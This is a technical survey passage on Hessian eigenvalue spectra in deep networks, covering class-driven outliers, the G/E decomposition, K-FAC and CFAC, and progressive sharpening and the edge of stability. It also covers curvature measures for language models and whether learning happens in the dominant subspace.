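The same paper, *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, looks for the source of the class averages within each layer. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's inputs, called features, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, called backpropagated errors. The gradient for a single weight is the feature at its input times the error at its output.

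Papyan's results suggest that this also holds approximately for the averages, so a layer's gradient centre for a class is close to the product of the class's mean features and its error centre. In a network with eight layers and 2,048 units in each hidden layer, the features and errors also had outliers, which disappeared when he projected out the class means. The outliers separated from the bulk towards the end of the network, where the class means of the features also became closer to perpendicular once he subtracted their overall mean.

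Weight matrices had the same pattern, which weight decay may explain. When the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, each weight matrix is proportional to the average product of errors and features, so it reflects their class means.

The product form helps to explain the disagreement between C and C − 1, because the cosine of the angle between two products is the product of the two cosines. In the last layer of a three-class network that spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, the error centres are at 120° to each other, with cosine −0.5. The cosine between two gradient centres is therefore −0.5 times the cosine between the corresponding features. The next table assumes gradient centres of length one.

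| Cosine between mean features of different classes | Cosine between gradient centres | Eigenvalues of G₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | −0.5 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| −0.5 (120° apart) | 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |

The last row has the pattern that Papyan considers typical, with one outlier larger than the other C − 1. He attributes the largest outlier to the overall mean. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) concludes instead that the overall mean gives the smallest outlier, as in the first row. Its evidence is a ten-class ResNet-50 with eight clear outliers, from 20.5 to 828.6, and a ninth eigenvalue near zero. These values come from a single Lanczos run with m = 10, which in the usual notation means ten steps, too few to distinguish C outliers from C − 1.

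Both views can be right for different matrices. ReLU features are never negative, so the cosine between two classes' mean features cannot be negative. Only the first two rows of the table and the cases between them therefore apply to the last layer of a ReLU network. In those cases, the overall mean never gives the largest eigenvalue of G₁. Papyan's direct evidence that the overall mean produces the largest outlier comes from features, errors and weights, but he subtracted all the class centres together from the full matrix G.

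According to *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025), the three-level decomposition helped motivate later work by Papyan, Han and Donoho on neural collapse. In neural collapse, the last-layer features of each class cluster tightly around their mean late in training, and the class means, measured from the overall mean, end up with equal lengths and equal angles between them.

### A spectrum without E

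If the features are held fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression, for which E is zero. Papyan calculated the average spectrum of its Hessian for perpendicular class means of squared length s, with independent noise of variance 1 added to each feature. He fixed the predicted probabilities at 1 − α for the true class and an equal share of α for each of the others.

With 10 classes, 1,000 features, s = 100 and α = 0.1, the formula gives these eigenvalues:

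| Number of eigenvalues | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | cluster centres |
| 80 | 0.13 | differences between groups of the same class |
| 8,910 | 0.021 | noise in the features |
| 1,000 | 0 | equal changes to all logits |

All three levels appear, and the secondary eigenvalues lie above the bulk. A Hessian can therefore have a bulk without any contribution from E. The larger s is, the further the outliers are from the bulk, which led Papyan to argue that the ratio between them predicts classification errors. In a trained classifier, however, α depends on s and on the noise, and the calculation omits this dependence.

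### A correction to K-FAC

The link between features and errors also matters for K-FAC, an optimisation method that James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015. K-FAC approximates each layer's block of G by a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of another. The two matrices are the second moments of the features and of the errors. The approximation treats features and errors as independent, so it pairs each class's features with the errors of every other class.

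Suppose there are two equally common classes, with perpendicular unit features and perpendicular unit errors. The true block has two nonzero eigenvalues, both 0.5. Each of K-FAC's two factors also has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so their Kronecker product has four eigenvalues of 0.25. The eigenvalues have the correct sum, but K-FAC produces twice as many outliers, each half the correct size.

Papyan's alternative, CFAC, forms a separate Kronecker product for each class and averages them. It is exact in the example above. In the later layers of his eight-layer network, CFAC's outliers matched those of G much better than K-FAC's did. In earlier layers the improvement depended on the dataset, and CFAC did not improve on K-FAC in the second layer on CIFAR-10.

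This comparison covers only eigenvalues. Two matrices with the same eigenvalues can have different eigenvectors, and the paper does not show that CFAC speeds up training. K-FAC can invert a block by inverting its two small factors, but this shortcut does not work for CFAC's sum of Kronecker products.

### From logits to classes on ImageNet

Each cluster centre averages the group means for one true class over the wrong logits, which makes sense only if those means resemble each other. On ImageNet, they did not at the start of training. Papyan plotted the group means of ResNet50 and VGG16 using t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to the plane and tends to keep neighbours together. At first, the means clustered by logit c′, regardless of true class. They then clustered by true class c from about epoch 18 in ResNet50 and epoch 10 in VGG16, where an epoch is one pass through the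 training data.

These times are rough because the plots show only ten of the thousand classes, at epochs 1, 10, 18, 33 and 350. The paper is also inconsistent about the training sets. In the main text, ResNet50 is trained on 600 images per class and VGG16 on the full dataset, but one caption reverses this. An epoch on the full dataset has about twice as many steps, so the two figures don't show which network changed sooner.

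The last layer suggests a reason for the change. Early in training, the probabilities are nearly equal and the features of different classes point in similar directions. Vectors for the same logit therefore have a cosine close to 1 across classes, while vectors for different logits are nearly perpendicular. Late in training, the probability of the true class is close to 1, so the bracket in δ is roughly ∇z_c′ − ∇z_c. For a given true class, all the wrong logits share the term −∇z_c, which gives their vectors a cosine of 0.5. Vectors for the same wrong logit but different true classes have a cosine of 0.5 times the cosine between the classes' features. As the features separate, this product falls, and the vectors group more strongly by true class than by logit.

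Either way of grouping gives about C clusters. The number of outliers can therefore stay the same while the averages behind them change.

### Logit gradients that agree across examples

*Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and Ganguli, 2019) compared the raw logit gradients ∇z_k, without Papyan's subtraction and weighting. Gradients of the same logit pointed in similar directions for different examples, and slightly more so when the logit corresponded to the true class. Gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular. This held in fully connected and convolutional networks, with ReLU and tanh, before and after training.

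The raw gradients still group by logit despite the change on ImageNet, because they lack the shared term −∇z_c that brings the wrong logits of one class together.

Fort and Ganguli tested whether this alignment is enough to produce outliers by building a random model of G with 1,000 parameters, 300 examples and 10 classes. For each logit, they drew one random vector and added different noise to it for each example to get the logit gradients. The noise had 0.7 times the standard deviation of the vector. The average cosine between gradients of the same logit was 0.67, similar to their measurements. The spectrum had a bulk and nine outliers, so the pattern doesn't require real images or a particular architecture.

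There are nine outliers because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. Averaged over the examples, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ still sends the vector of ones to zero, so the fixed vectors contribute a matrix of rank at most C − 1. Fort and Ganguli also say, without showing the result, that fixed vectors of different lengths give C outliers. Their formula does not support this, because the rank limit holds for any lengths. A tenth outlier would need another source, such as logit gradients whose averages differ between true classes. Papyan's decomposition allows such differences, and Fort and Ganguli's measurements contain a small difference of this kind.

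### One layer at a time

In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked what produces the outliers in the Hessian block of a single layer. In a ReLU network, each example contributes the Kronecker product of M and xxᵀ to this block, where x is the layer's input and M is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. They conjectured that the average of these products over examples is close to the Kronecker product of the average M and the average xxᵀ, at least for the largest eigenvalues. K-FAC uses the same kind of approximation, and in their experiments it worked reasonably well for the top eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

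Most layers receive their inputs from a ReLU, so the inputs are never negative and have a large mean. In these experiments, the matrix formed from the mean input was on average 12 times as large as the covariance of the inputs. The average of xxᵀ therefore has one dominant eigenvalue, and the average of M must determine the number of outliers.

Wu and colleagues proved that the average of M for the first layer has approximate rank C − 1 in a large, randomly initialised two-layer network with Gaussian inputs. Its main directions are combinations of the second layer's rows, one for each logit, excluding the direction that changes all logits equally. An extension of this formula to deeper networks also agreed well with the top directions in most trained networks. The approximate rank matches the C − 1 outliers in the first row of the last-layer table, where all classes have similar features.

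An experiment with random labels shows that having C classes is not enough to produce a gap after about C eigenvalues. The gap appeared at initialization and after training on true labels, but not after training on random labels. At initialization it cannot depend on the labels, because a layer's block in a ReLU network comes from G, and the formula for G does not include the labels. Training then makes the weights depend on the labels. Images that share a random label have little in common, so the class average may be small, which would explain the missing gap.

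Two networks trained from different starting points also had similar top eigenvectors in each layer. The similarity was greatest when the comparison included as many eigenvectors as the layer has outputs (120 in the first fully connected layer of the small network LeNet5), rather than ten. Together, those 120 eigenvectors cover every output, each combined with the mean input, which is similar in both networks. The eigenvectors therefore depend on the layer's width as well as the number of classes.

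Batch normalisation weakens the pattern because it subtracts the mean that makes the average of xxᵀ nearly rank one. Ghorbani and colleagues found smaller outliers in networks with batch normalisation, and Papyan explains this similarly, saying that subtracting the overall mean of the features shrinks the class means. But his VGG11 used batch normalisation and still had about ten outliers.

### Regression and language models

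All the trained networks in these studies are classifiers, and Papyan left regression for future work. The argument about means suggests that in regression with squared loss and K outputs, the mean gradients can produce up to K outliers instead of K − 1. G is then the average of ∑ ∇f_k ∇f_kᵀ, the mean gradient of each output can produce one outlier, and there is no softmax to remove a direction. The single linear unit of Le Cun, Kanter and Solla is a very simple case, but it fits this prediction, with one output and one isolated eigenvalue.

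Language models are classifiers whose classes are the tokens in their vocabulary, and they often have far more classes than features. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) includes an experiment with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a network width of 768. Papyan predicted that a spectrum would not separate into a bulk and outliers if there were more classes than feature dimensions.

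For the features, the prediction follows from counting, because 768 features cannot have 50,000 outliers. This argument does not extend to G, because the gradient centres are products of features and errors, and the last layer's errors have one entry for each token. Even if every token had the same mean features, the error centres could still give C − 1 outliers.

The transformer that Meterez and colleagues measured supports this reasoning, since the head of its spectrum had about as many eigenvalues as its vocabulary had tokens. The model must have had fewer features than classes, because a single standard transformer layer as wide as its vocabulary would have about 800 million parameters, several times more than the whole model. The eigenvalue count is too approximate to distinguish C from C − 1.

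There is no comparable test on larger models, because the Lanczos runs by Granziol and Juarev used far too few steps to count one outlier per token.

A clean gap is also less likely in language than in image datasets with equally large classes, because each class centre contributes to G in proportion to the class's share of the examples. Other things being equal, a token that is a thousand times rarer than another produces an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller. Rare tokens could therefore have class means like any other class without producing visible outliers.

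## How the two parts change during training, 2018–2026

The number of outliers depends mainly on the number of classes, but their size and the amount of negative curvature change throughout training. These changes reflect the shifting balance between G and E as the network fits its data. They also depend on the network's design and on the learning rate η, the step size of gradient descent.

### Negative curvature at the start and the end

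At a random starting point, large negative eigenvalues dominate the Hessian's spectrum. Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum of ResNet-32, a residual network with 460,000 parameters, as it trained on CIFAR-10. The large negative eigenvalues disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the run, and they also disappeared early in training on ImageNet. Only E can produce negative eigenvalues, so either E shrank or G grew enough to cancel E's most negative part. The experiment measured only the full Hessian, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

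After that, the overall shape of the spectrum was stable. More than 99.99% of the 460,000 eigenvalues stayed close to zero, so at most 46 did not.

On ImageNet, however, much negative curvature remained at the end of training. In ResNet-18, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues added up to 0.434 and those of the positive ones to 0.449, on the scale of the estimated density. The negative eigenvalues made up about 41% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, compared with 12% on CIFAR-10. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that earlier work found tiny negative eigenvalues because it used small datasets, which a network can fit perfectly. This agrees with the algebra, since E is zero at a perfect fit.

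Their CIFAR-10 networks also used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the true class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the classes. When the predictions match these targets, the slopes are zero, so E is zero, but G is not because p(1 − p) is still about 0.09. Label smoothing therefore favours positive eigenvalues at the end of training, whatever the size of the dataset.

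### The rise and fall of G

Papyan tracked G and E separately in VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, using several training-set sizes. At each size, G grew to a peak and then shrank until it was negligible compared with E. G peaked at about the point where the training error, after falling rapidly for the first few epochs, began to fall slowly.

The plots divide all eigenvalues by the edge of E's bulk at the same epoch, so they show only the relative size of the two parts. If G stayed constant while E halved, G would appear to double.

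Part of the rise and fall follows from the softmax. Let p be the predicted probability of the correct class. The diagonal entry of the middle matrix A for that class is p(1 − p), and the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit has magnitude 1 − p.

| p | Weight in G, p(1 − p) | Weight in E, 1 − p | G's weight divided by E's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
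| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With ten classes, p starts near 0.1. The weight in G rises until p reaches 0.5, then falls by a factor of about 25 as p goes from 0.5 to 0.99. If a network keeps growing more confident in its training labels, the curvature in G therefore eventually falls, even if the logit gradients stay the same.

But E's weight also falls, by a factor of 50 over the same range, and the ratio of G's weight to E's is p, which only rises. The weights can therefore explain why G first gains on E and later shrinks in absolute terms, but not why E comes to dominate. E could dominate because the second derivatives of the logits grow relative to the products of first derivatives, or because the contributions to E cancel less completely. A few badly fitted examples could also be responsible, since at p = 0.01 E's weight is 100 times G's. Papyan's spectra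 are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

During training on a fixed training set, the eigenvalues of G from variation within groups and those from differences between groups of the same class moved apart. Adding training examples at a fixed epoch brought them closer together. Papyan concluded that the covariance of the gradients changes during training, contrary to an earlier claim that it stays approximately constant.

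### Batch normalisation and the outliers

Batch normalisation makes the absolute size of eigenvalues hard to interpret. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalised layer leaves the layer's output unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to those weights and divides their curvature by four. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used the ratio λ₁/λ_K, which does not depend on the overall scale, where K is the number of classes and the eigenvalues are ordered from largest to smallest. They expected K − 1 outliers, so λ_K would belong to the bulk and the ratio would be large. If a network has K outliers, λ_K is one of them, and the ratio understates the gap between the outliers and the bulk.

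"An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density" (Ghorbani et al., 2019) compares networks with and without batch normalisation, removing it from ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and adding it to a VGG network. In every comparison, the network without normalisation had larger outliers relative to the rest of the spectrum. In ResNet-32, this difference was significant throughout training.

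Ghorbani and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation speeds up training by suppressing outliers. One proposed mechanism is that outliers limit the learning rate, which slows progress along directions with small eigenvalues. For a quadratic loss, the largest stable learning rate is 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. At that rate, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − 2λ/λ₁. If λ is a thousandth of λ₁, the factor is 0.998, so halving the distance takes about 350 steps. These slow directions matter if they contribute much of the loss. In a converged ResNet-32 without normalisation, the eigenvalues close to zero made up almost half of the total absolute value of the spectrum. A second proposed mechanism is that outliers concentrate the gradient in the directions of their eigenvectors.

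To test the theory, they changed only how batch normalisation calculates its means and variances, using the full dataset instead of the current batch. Earlier researchers had found that this change makes training slow and unstable, so the theory predicts that outliers should return. The outliers did return, and the network trained much more slowly. The largest eigenvalue was roughly the same in the two networks throughout training, so it cannot by itself predict the speed of training.

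The test confirms the prediction about outliers, but it does not show that they caused the slow training. With full-dataset statistics, the learning rate had to be 100 times smaller, and it had to be zero for the first 400 steps so that the statistics could stabilize. A learning rate that small would slow training regardless of the spectrum. The outliers also do not explain why such a small rate was necessary, since the largest eigenvalue had not increased.

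The same study compared ResNet-32 with and without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Without residual connections, all the eigenvalues were substantially closer to zero. This contradicts well-known two-dimensional plots in which residual connections make the loss smoother. However, the study compared absolute eigenvalue sizes, which in normalised networks also depend on the scale of the weights.

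### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

When gradient descent uses the full training set at every step, the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, tends to rise until it is close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then to oscillate around that value. The rise is known as progressive sharpening, and the oscillation takes place at the "edge of stability". There, the loss no longer falls at every step, but it continues to fall over longer periods. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published this finding in 2021, and *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises it.

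The value 2/η is the stability limit for a quadratic loss. At a displacement s from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the gradient is λs, so each step multiplies s by 1 − ηλ, and the size of s grows once λ exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At both λ = 19 and λ = 21, s changes sign at every step, but its size shrinks by 10% per step at 19 and grows by 10% per step at 21. After 20 steps at λ = 21, it is almost seven times as large.

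On a quadratic this growth would never stop, but in a network the curvature changes as the weights move. Alex Damian and colleagues attributed the stability to a third-order effect, in which large oscillations reduce the sharpness. The two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)² gives a simple example. At a = 2, b = 0.5 the fit is perfect and the sharpness is 4.25. If η = 0.5, the threshold is 4, so a small error r = ab − 1 alternates in sign and grows. But every step also multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², which brings the two weights closer in size. Among perfect fits, those with weights closer in size have lower sharpness. If r starts at 0.05 and a² − b² at 3.75, the sharpness of the minimum with the current a² − b² falls below 4 within 20 steps, and the oscillation then dies away. In deep networks, progressive sharpening keeps raising the sharpness again, so it stays near the threshold instead.

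### Why the sharpness rises

*On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) starts its explanation from G because the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian closely follow those of G during training in many experiments. They also did so in the language model of Meterez and colleagues, but they should stop doing so once G has shrunk below E, as G eventually did in Papyan's networks.

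G has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a smaller matrix with one row for each pair of example and logit. This matrix is a sum over layers, where each layer's term combines the sensitivity of the layer's output to its weights with the sensitivity of the logits to that output. The largest eigenvalue of G should therefore grow if later layers amplify changes more strongly.

MacDonald and colleagues link this amplification to the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Training must make this matrix larger if similar inputs have different labels. Suppose two images are 5 units apart and belong to different classes, so their target probability vectors are 1.41 apart. If each prediction is within 0.6 of its target, the predictions differ by at least 0.21, which requires an average slope of at least 0.04 between the two images. If each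 is within 0.1, the slope must be at least 0.24. They use this argument to prove a lower bound on the largest Jacobian over the training set, with a correction for how much the Jacobian varies around each example.

The account assumes, without proof, that a larger Jacobian leads to a larger sharpness. To test the account, they trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and varying amounts of label smoothing. Smoothing brings the targets closer together, so the network can fit them with gentler slopes. As predicted, more smoothing led to less growth in both the Jacobian and the sharpness. The change in p(1 − p) is unlikely to explain this, because smoothing keeps the network less confident, which makes p(1 − p) larger late in training. But smoothing also limits how large the logits need to be, so it may have reduced other sensitivities in G as well as the Jacobian.

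In a second test, moving the inputs closer together made the Jacobian grow faster but did not necessarily increase sharpening. MacDonald and colleagues explain that the change also reduced the outputs' sensitivity to the weights, which enters G separately. The first layer's sensitivity to its input does not enter G. This helps explain why models that are linear in their parameters do not sharpen and why very wide networks, which behave similarly, sharpen less.

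*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpening occurs only if the initial sharpness is lower than the sharpness at which training stabilises, and if the effective learning rate allows sharpness to increase.

### Adaptive optimisers and language models

The 2/η threshold does not apply to AdamW, the optimizer usually used to train language models. AdamW is based on Adam, which averages recent gradients and divides each component by a running estimate of that component's typical size. This amounts to gradient descent with momentum in rescaled coordinates, so the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2) Hess P^(−1/2), where P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors. This eigenvalue, called the preconditioned sharpness, can change even if the Hessian does not.

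Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the threshold with weight decay of strength γ, the "W" in AdamW:

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

β₁ sets how slowly Adam's running average of past gradients decays. At the common value β₁ = 0.9, the second factor is 19. With η = 0.001 and weight decay γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 38,000, only about 2 lower than it would be without weight decay.

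Critical sharpness measures curvature in large models without computing eigenvalues. It is defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the next update would increase the loss. Finding η_c usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. It therefore cannot exceed the true sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, and it changes if the gradient turns towards or away from the outlier eigenvectors. In small networks trained on full batches, the true sharpness rose gradually from the start, whereas critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped.

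Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It fell rapidly early in training, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pre-training and a further stage of 50 billion tokens. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale, though critical sharpness is a proxy that also depends on the gradient's direction.

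Cai and colleagues tested the edge of stability more directly in models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Training on small batches complicates the threshold because each batch has its own Hessian. For example, if the curvature along some direction is 0 in half of the batches and 2λ in the others, its average is λ, but each step at learning rate η multiplies the mean squared distance from the minimum by 1 − 2ηλ + 2η²λ². This factor exceeds 1 when λ is greater than 1/η, half the usual limit. Checking whether the sharpness is near 2/η is therefore not enough to test for the edge of stability.

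Instead, they froze the quadratic approximation of each batch's loss at a saved point in training and simulated the optimiser on it at a range of learning rates. The critical learning rate is the lowest rate at which the simulated weights diverged, and training is at the edge of stability if the actual rate is close to it. They examined more than 3,000 points from over 100 runs. Training was often, but not always, at the edge of stability. It could leave the edge when the learning rate became small, and below a certain batch size it was not at the edge for most of training. In one set of runs, training was at the edge for more of the run with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences than with batches of 256.

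Before running these simulations, they had to cancel the negative curvature, which makes a quadratic approximation unstable at any learning rate η. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −μ, each step multiplies the distance from the stationary point by 1 + ημ, so a smaller η only slows the growth. Negative curvature was present throughout pre-training. After the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. E therefore remains relevant throughout pre-training in these models, even though G probably determines the largest eigenvalue.

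Both studies concern Adam-type optimisers. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) extends the question to Muon, a newer optimiser, in models with up to a billion parameters.

### What happens when the learning rate falls

Ghorbani and colleagues found that when the learning rate of ResNet-32 fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at step 40,000, the large eigenvalues shrank substantially and the spectral density fell everywhere except very close to zero. The spectra were stable before and after the drop, so the change lasted. The sharpness fell even though a lower learning rate raises the stability threshold, which gives the sharpness room to grow. The result also contradicted a popular hypothesis that lower learning rates lead to sharper minima.

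Kalra and colleagues, by contrast, found that the preconditioned sharpness of small language models rose as the learning rate decayed, which agrees with Cohen's earlier results. The rise in OLMo-2 also fits this pattern, because its learning rate fell continuously after warm-up.

Confidence may explain the difference. ResNet-32 sees the same images many times, and a high learning rate adds noise that prevents a close fit. If lowering the rate raises the typical probability of the correct class from 0.7 to 0.9, p(1 − p) falls from 0.21 to 0.09, and G could shrink by more than half. A language model that reads most of its text only once cannot gain as much confidence by memorising it, so sharpening could outweigh the effect of confidence. No one has tested this explanation by comparing p(1 − p) before and after the learning rate drops.

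The size of a drop in the learning rate also affects whether training returns to the edge of stability. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, an abrupt drop left the critical learning rate well above the new actual rate. In some runs, the critical rate then fell and training returned to the edge of stability. After sufficiently large drops, training did not return there before the run ended.

### A negative outlier that reveals a learnable feature

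The outliers of trained classifiers are positive and come from G. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026), the important outlier is negative, and in wide networks it comes from E. Its presence indicates that the network has enough data to learn a feature that gradient descent misses at first.

The theory covers networks with one hidden layer, where full-batch gradient descent trains only the first layer. Each input is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends only on the input's projections onto a few hidden directions and on noise. The number of examples n and the dimension d go to infinity with n/d fixed, while the number of hidden directions stays constant. The results apply to networks with one hidden unit or many. The activation must be smooth with bounded first and second derivatives, and the loss must satisfy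 similar bounds.

Some hidden directions are easy to learn because the gradient has a component along them from the start. An example of a hard direction is one where the label is y = z², with z the projection of the input on that direction. By symmetry, the average of y·z is zero, so the labels give the gradient no component along the direction. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the weights remain almost perpendicular to the hard directions.

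The hidden direction can show up in the Hessian because the Hessian contains products of two inputs. Suppose the network's output is zero, the loss is squared error, and the activation's second derivative is 1. The slope of the loss is then −y, and one unit's block of E is proportional to the average of −y·xxᵀ. This average has eigenvalue −3 along the hidden direction, because z⁴ averages 3, and −1 along every other direction. With a limited number of examples per dimension, however, random variation spreads the other eigenvalues into a wide bulk that can hide the one at −3.

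The amount of data per input dimension, n/d, therefore has a critical value. Above it, after enough training steps, at least one negative eigenvalue lies below the bulk, and its eigenvector has a component along the hard directions that does not vanish as d grows. Below it, the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues have no such component. This transition is of the same kind as the BBP transition. In wide networks, G changes the lowest eigenvalue only by an amount inversely proportional to the width. With a single hidden unit, both parts of the Hessian contribute to it.

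By a heuristic argument, negative curvature should amplify the small random overlap between the weights and the hidden direction. With d = 5,000, this overlap starts at about 0.014. If it grows by 1% per step, it takes about 430 steps to approach 1. Near the threshold, the outlier is barely separated from the bulk, and learning takes longer.

In simulations of a single GELU unit learning y = z², training began to succeed close to the predicted threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension. The best known spectral method needs only 0.5 examples per dimension in theory, about one-twelfth as many as gradient descent from a random start. With 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value. The test loss fell later, as the unit aligned with the hidden direction. This delayed improvement on new data is known as grokking.

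The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU. When only one layer of a ReLU network is trained, its block of E is zero. If the loss is also convex in the outputs, the computed Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so this signal cannot appear. In practical networks the hidden directions are also unknown, so we cannot tell from a negative outlier whether its eigenvector represents a useful feature.

### Using these signals in practice

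Training at the edge of stability is normal and does not mean that the learning rate is too high. A critical learning rate far below the actual one is a better warning sign. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues with a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical rate averaged about a tenth of the actual rate. Peak rates this far above the best range also led to a higher final loss.

The sharpness alone can be a poor guide to the largest usable learning rate. According to Kalra and colleagues, earlier experiments found that the learning rate at which the loss increases can be as high as 40 divided by the sharpness. For a quadratic loss, the limit is 2 divided by the sharpness.

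Estimating the negative eigenvalues of the full Hessian requires a large sample, because the lowest eigenvalue of a batch Hessian is on average at or below that of the full Hessian. For example, if one batch has curvatures −1 and 1 along two directions and another has 1 and −1 along the same two directions, their average Hessian is zero, but each batch has an eigenvalue of −1. Cai and colleagues therefore estimated the lowest eigenvalue from a stream of different batches.

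Low sharpness does not reliably predict good performance on new data. When MacDonald and colleagues trained ResNet-18 without weight decay until its loss was near zero, the sharpness almost vanished, but the gap between training and test loss was relatively large. Under cross-entropy, growing confidence can shrink both G and E without making the network generalise better. Weight decay led to sharper solutions with a smaller gap. Label smoothing, data augmentation, blending pairs of training images, and sharpness-aware minimisation all restrained the input-output Jacobian at least initially, but only sharpness-aware minimisation controlled the sharpness. The Jacobian generally tracked the gap better than the sharpness did, although the relationship reversed for ResNet-18 with large batches at the highest learning rate.

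Critical sharpness can also help in choosing the data mixture for fine-tuning, where new training can damage existing abilities. Kalra and colleagues calculated update directions for OLMo-2 from different mixtures of its original data and mathematics text, then measured how far the model could move in each direction before its loss rose on each of several tasks. By this measure, the best compromise was about 70% original data. In training runs of one billion tokens, about 60% gave the best balance between a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. The highest mathematics scores came from mixtures with little original data and learning rates large enough to increase the loss on that data. The measure therefore helps preserve old abilities, but it does not identify the best settings for learning a new one.

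Other spectra take less computation to monitor than the Hessian's. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) mainly uses the covariance of a language model's internal activations, whose eigenvalues decline roughly as a power of their rank. Within a family of models trained with different batch sizes, runs with a steeper decline early in training tended to need more tokens to reach a target loss. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers, the largest of which had 3.57 billion parameters. However, the 36-layer experiments compared only four batch sizes, and four values fall into a perfect order by chance once in 24 cases. The correlation also depended on the layer, and was weak or inconsistent in early and middle layers.

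Liu and colleagues also measured the singular values of a matrix of gradients, one from each text sequence. For a given weight matrix, the squares of these singular values, divided by the number of sequences, are the eigenvalues of the corresponding block of Σ. They show how concentrated the gradients are but do not measure the curvature in G or E.

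## Whether learning happens in the outlier directions, 2018–2026

The eigenvectors of the outliers span the dominant subspace, which has about as many dimensions as there are classes. A ten-class network with ten million parameters therefore has a dominant subspace of about ten dimensions. All the directions perpendicular to it form the bulk subspace. In 2018 researchers found that the gradient lies almost entirely in the dominant subspace, which suggested that networks learn there. Later experiments contradicted this, because networks stopped improving when researchers restricted updates to the dominant subspace, and usually kept improving when researchers removed the part of each update that lay in it.

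### The gradient's share in the dominant subspace

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) split the gradient g of the full training loss into a part g_top in the dominant subspace and a remainder in the bulk subspace. They tracked the share |g_top|²/|g|² during SGD training of three networks: a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three, the share started small and rose to nearly 1 early in training.

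For a wider range of settings, they used a measure that takes less compute, the cosine of the angle between g and Hess g. Its average late in short training runs was between 0.86 and 0.99 in nine setups. The lowest values came from networks trained on random labels and the highest from a regression task. A convolutional network trained with Adam reached 0.89.

The cosine is only an indirect measure of how much of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace. If all the bulk eigenvalues were exactly zero, the cosine could not exceed |g_top|/|g|, so a value of 0.86 would mean that the dominant subspace holds at least 74% of the gradient's squared length. But the cosine is 1 whenever the gradient points along a single eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, even one in the bulk.

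The dominant subspace also changed little after about the first 100 steps, although individual eigenvectors inside it sometimes rotated quickly. The span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. On ten-class problems, subspaces spanned by the top eigenvectors were nearly equally stable up to nine dimensions and less stable from ten onward. This fits a dominant subspace of C − 1 dimensions slightly better than one of C, where C is the number of classes.

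From these findings Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that "learning may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace". A small step −ηg changes the loss by about −η|g|². If 95% of |g|² lies in the dominant subspace, a step that uses only g_top should therefore achieve 95% of the full step's reduction in loss. They noted that this argument covers only a single step, and that repeated steps along g_top might change the spectrum or the subspace. They left testing repeated steps to later work.

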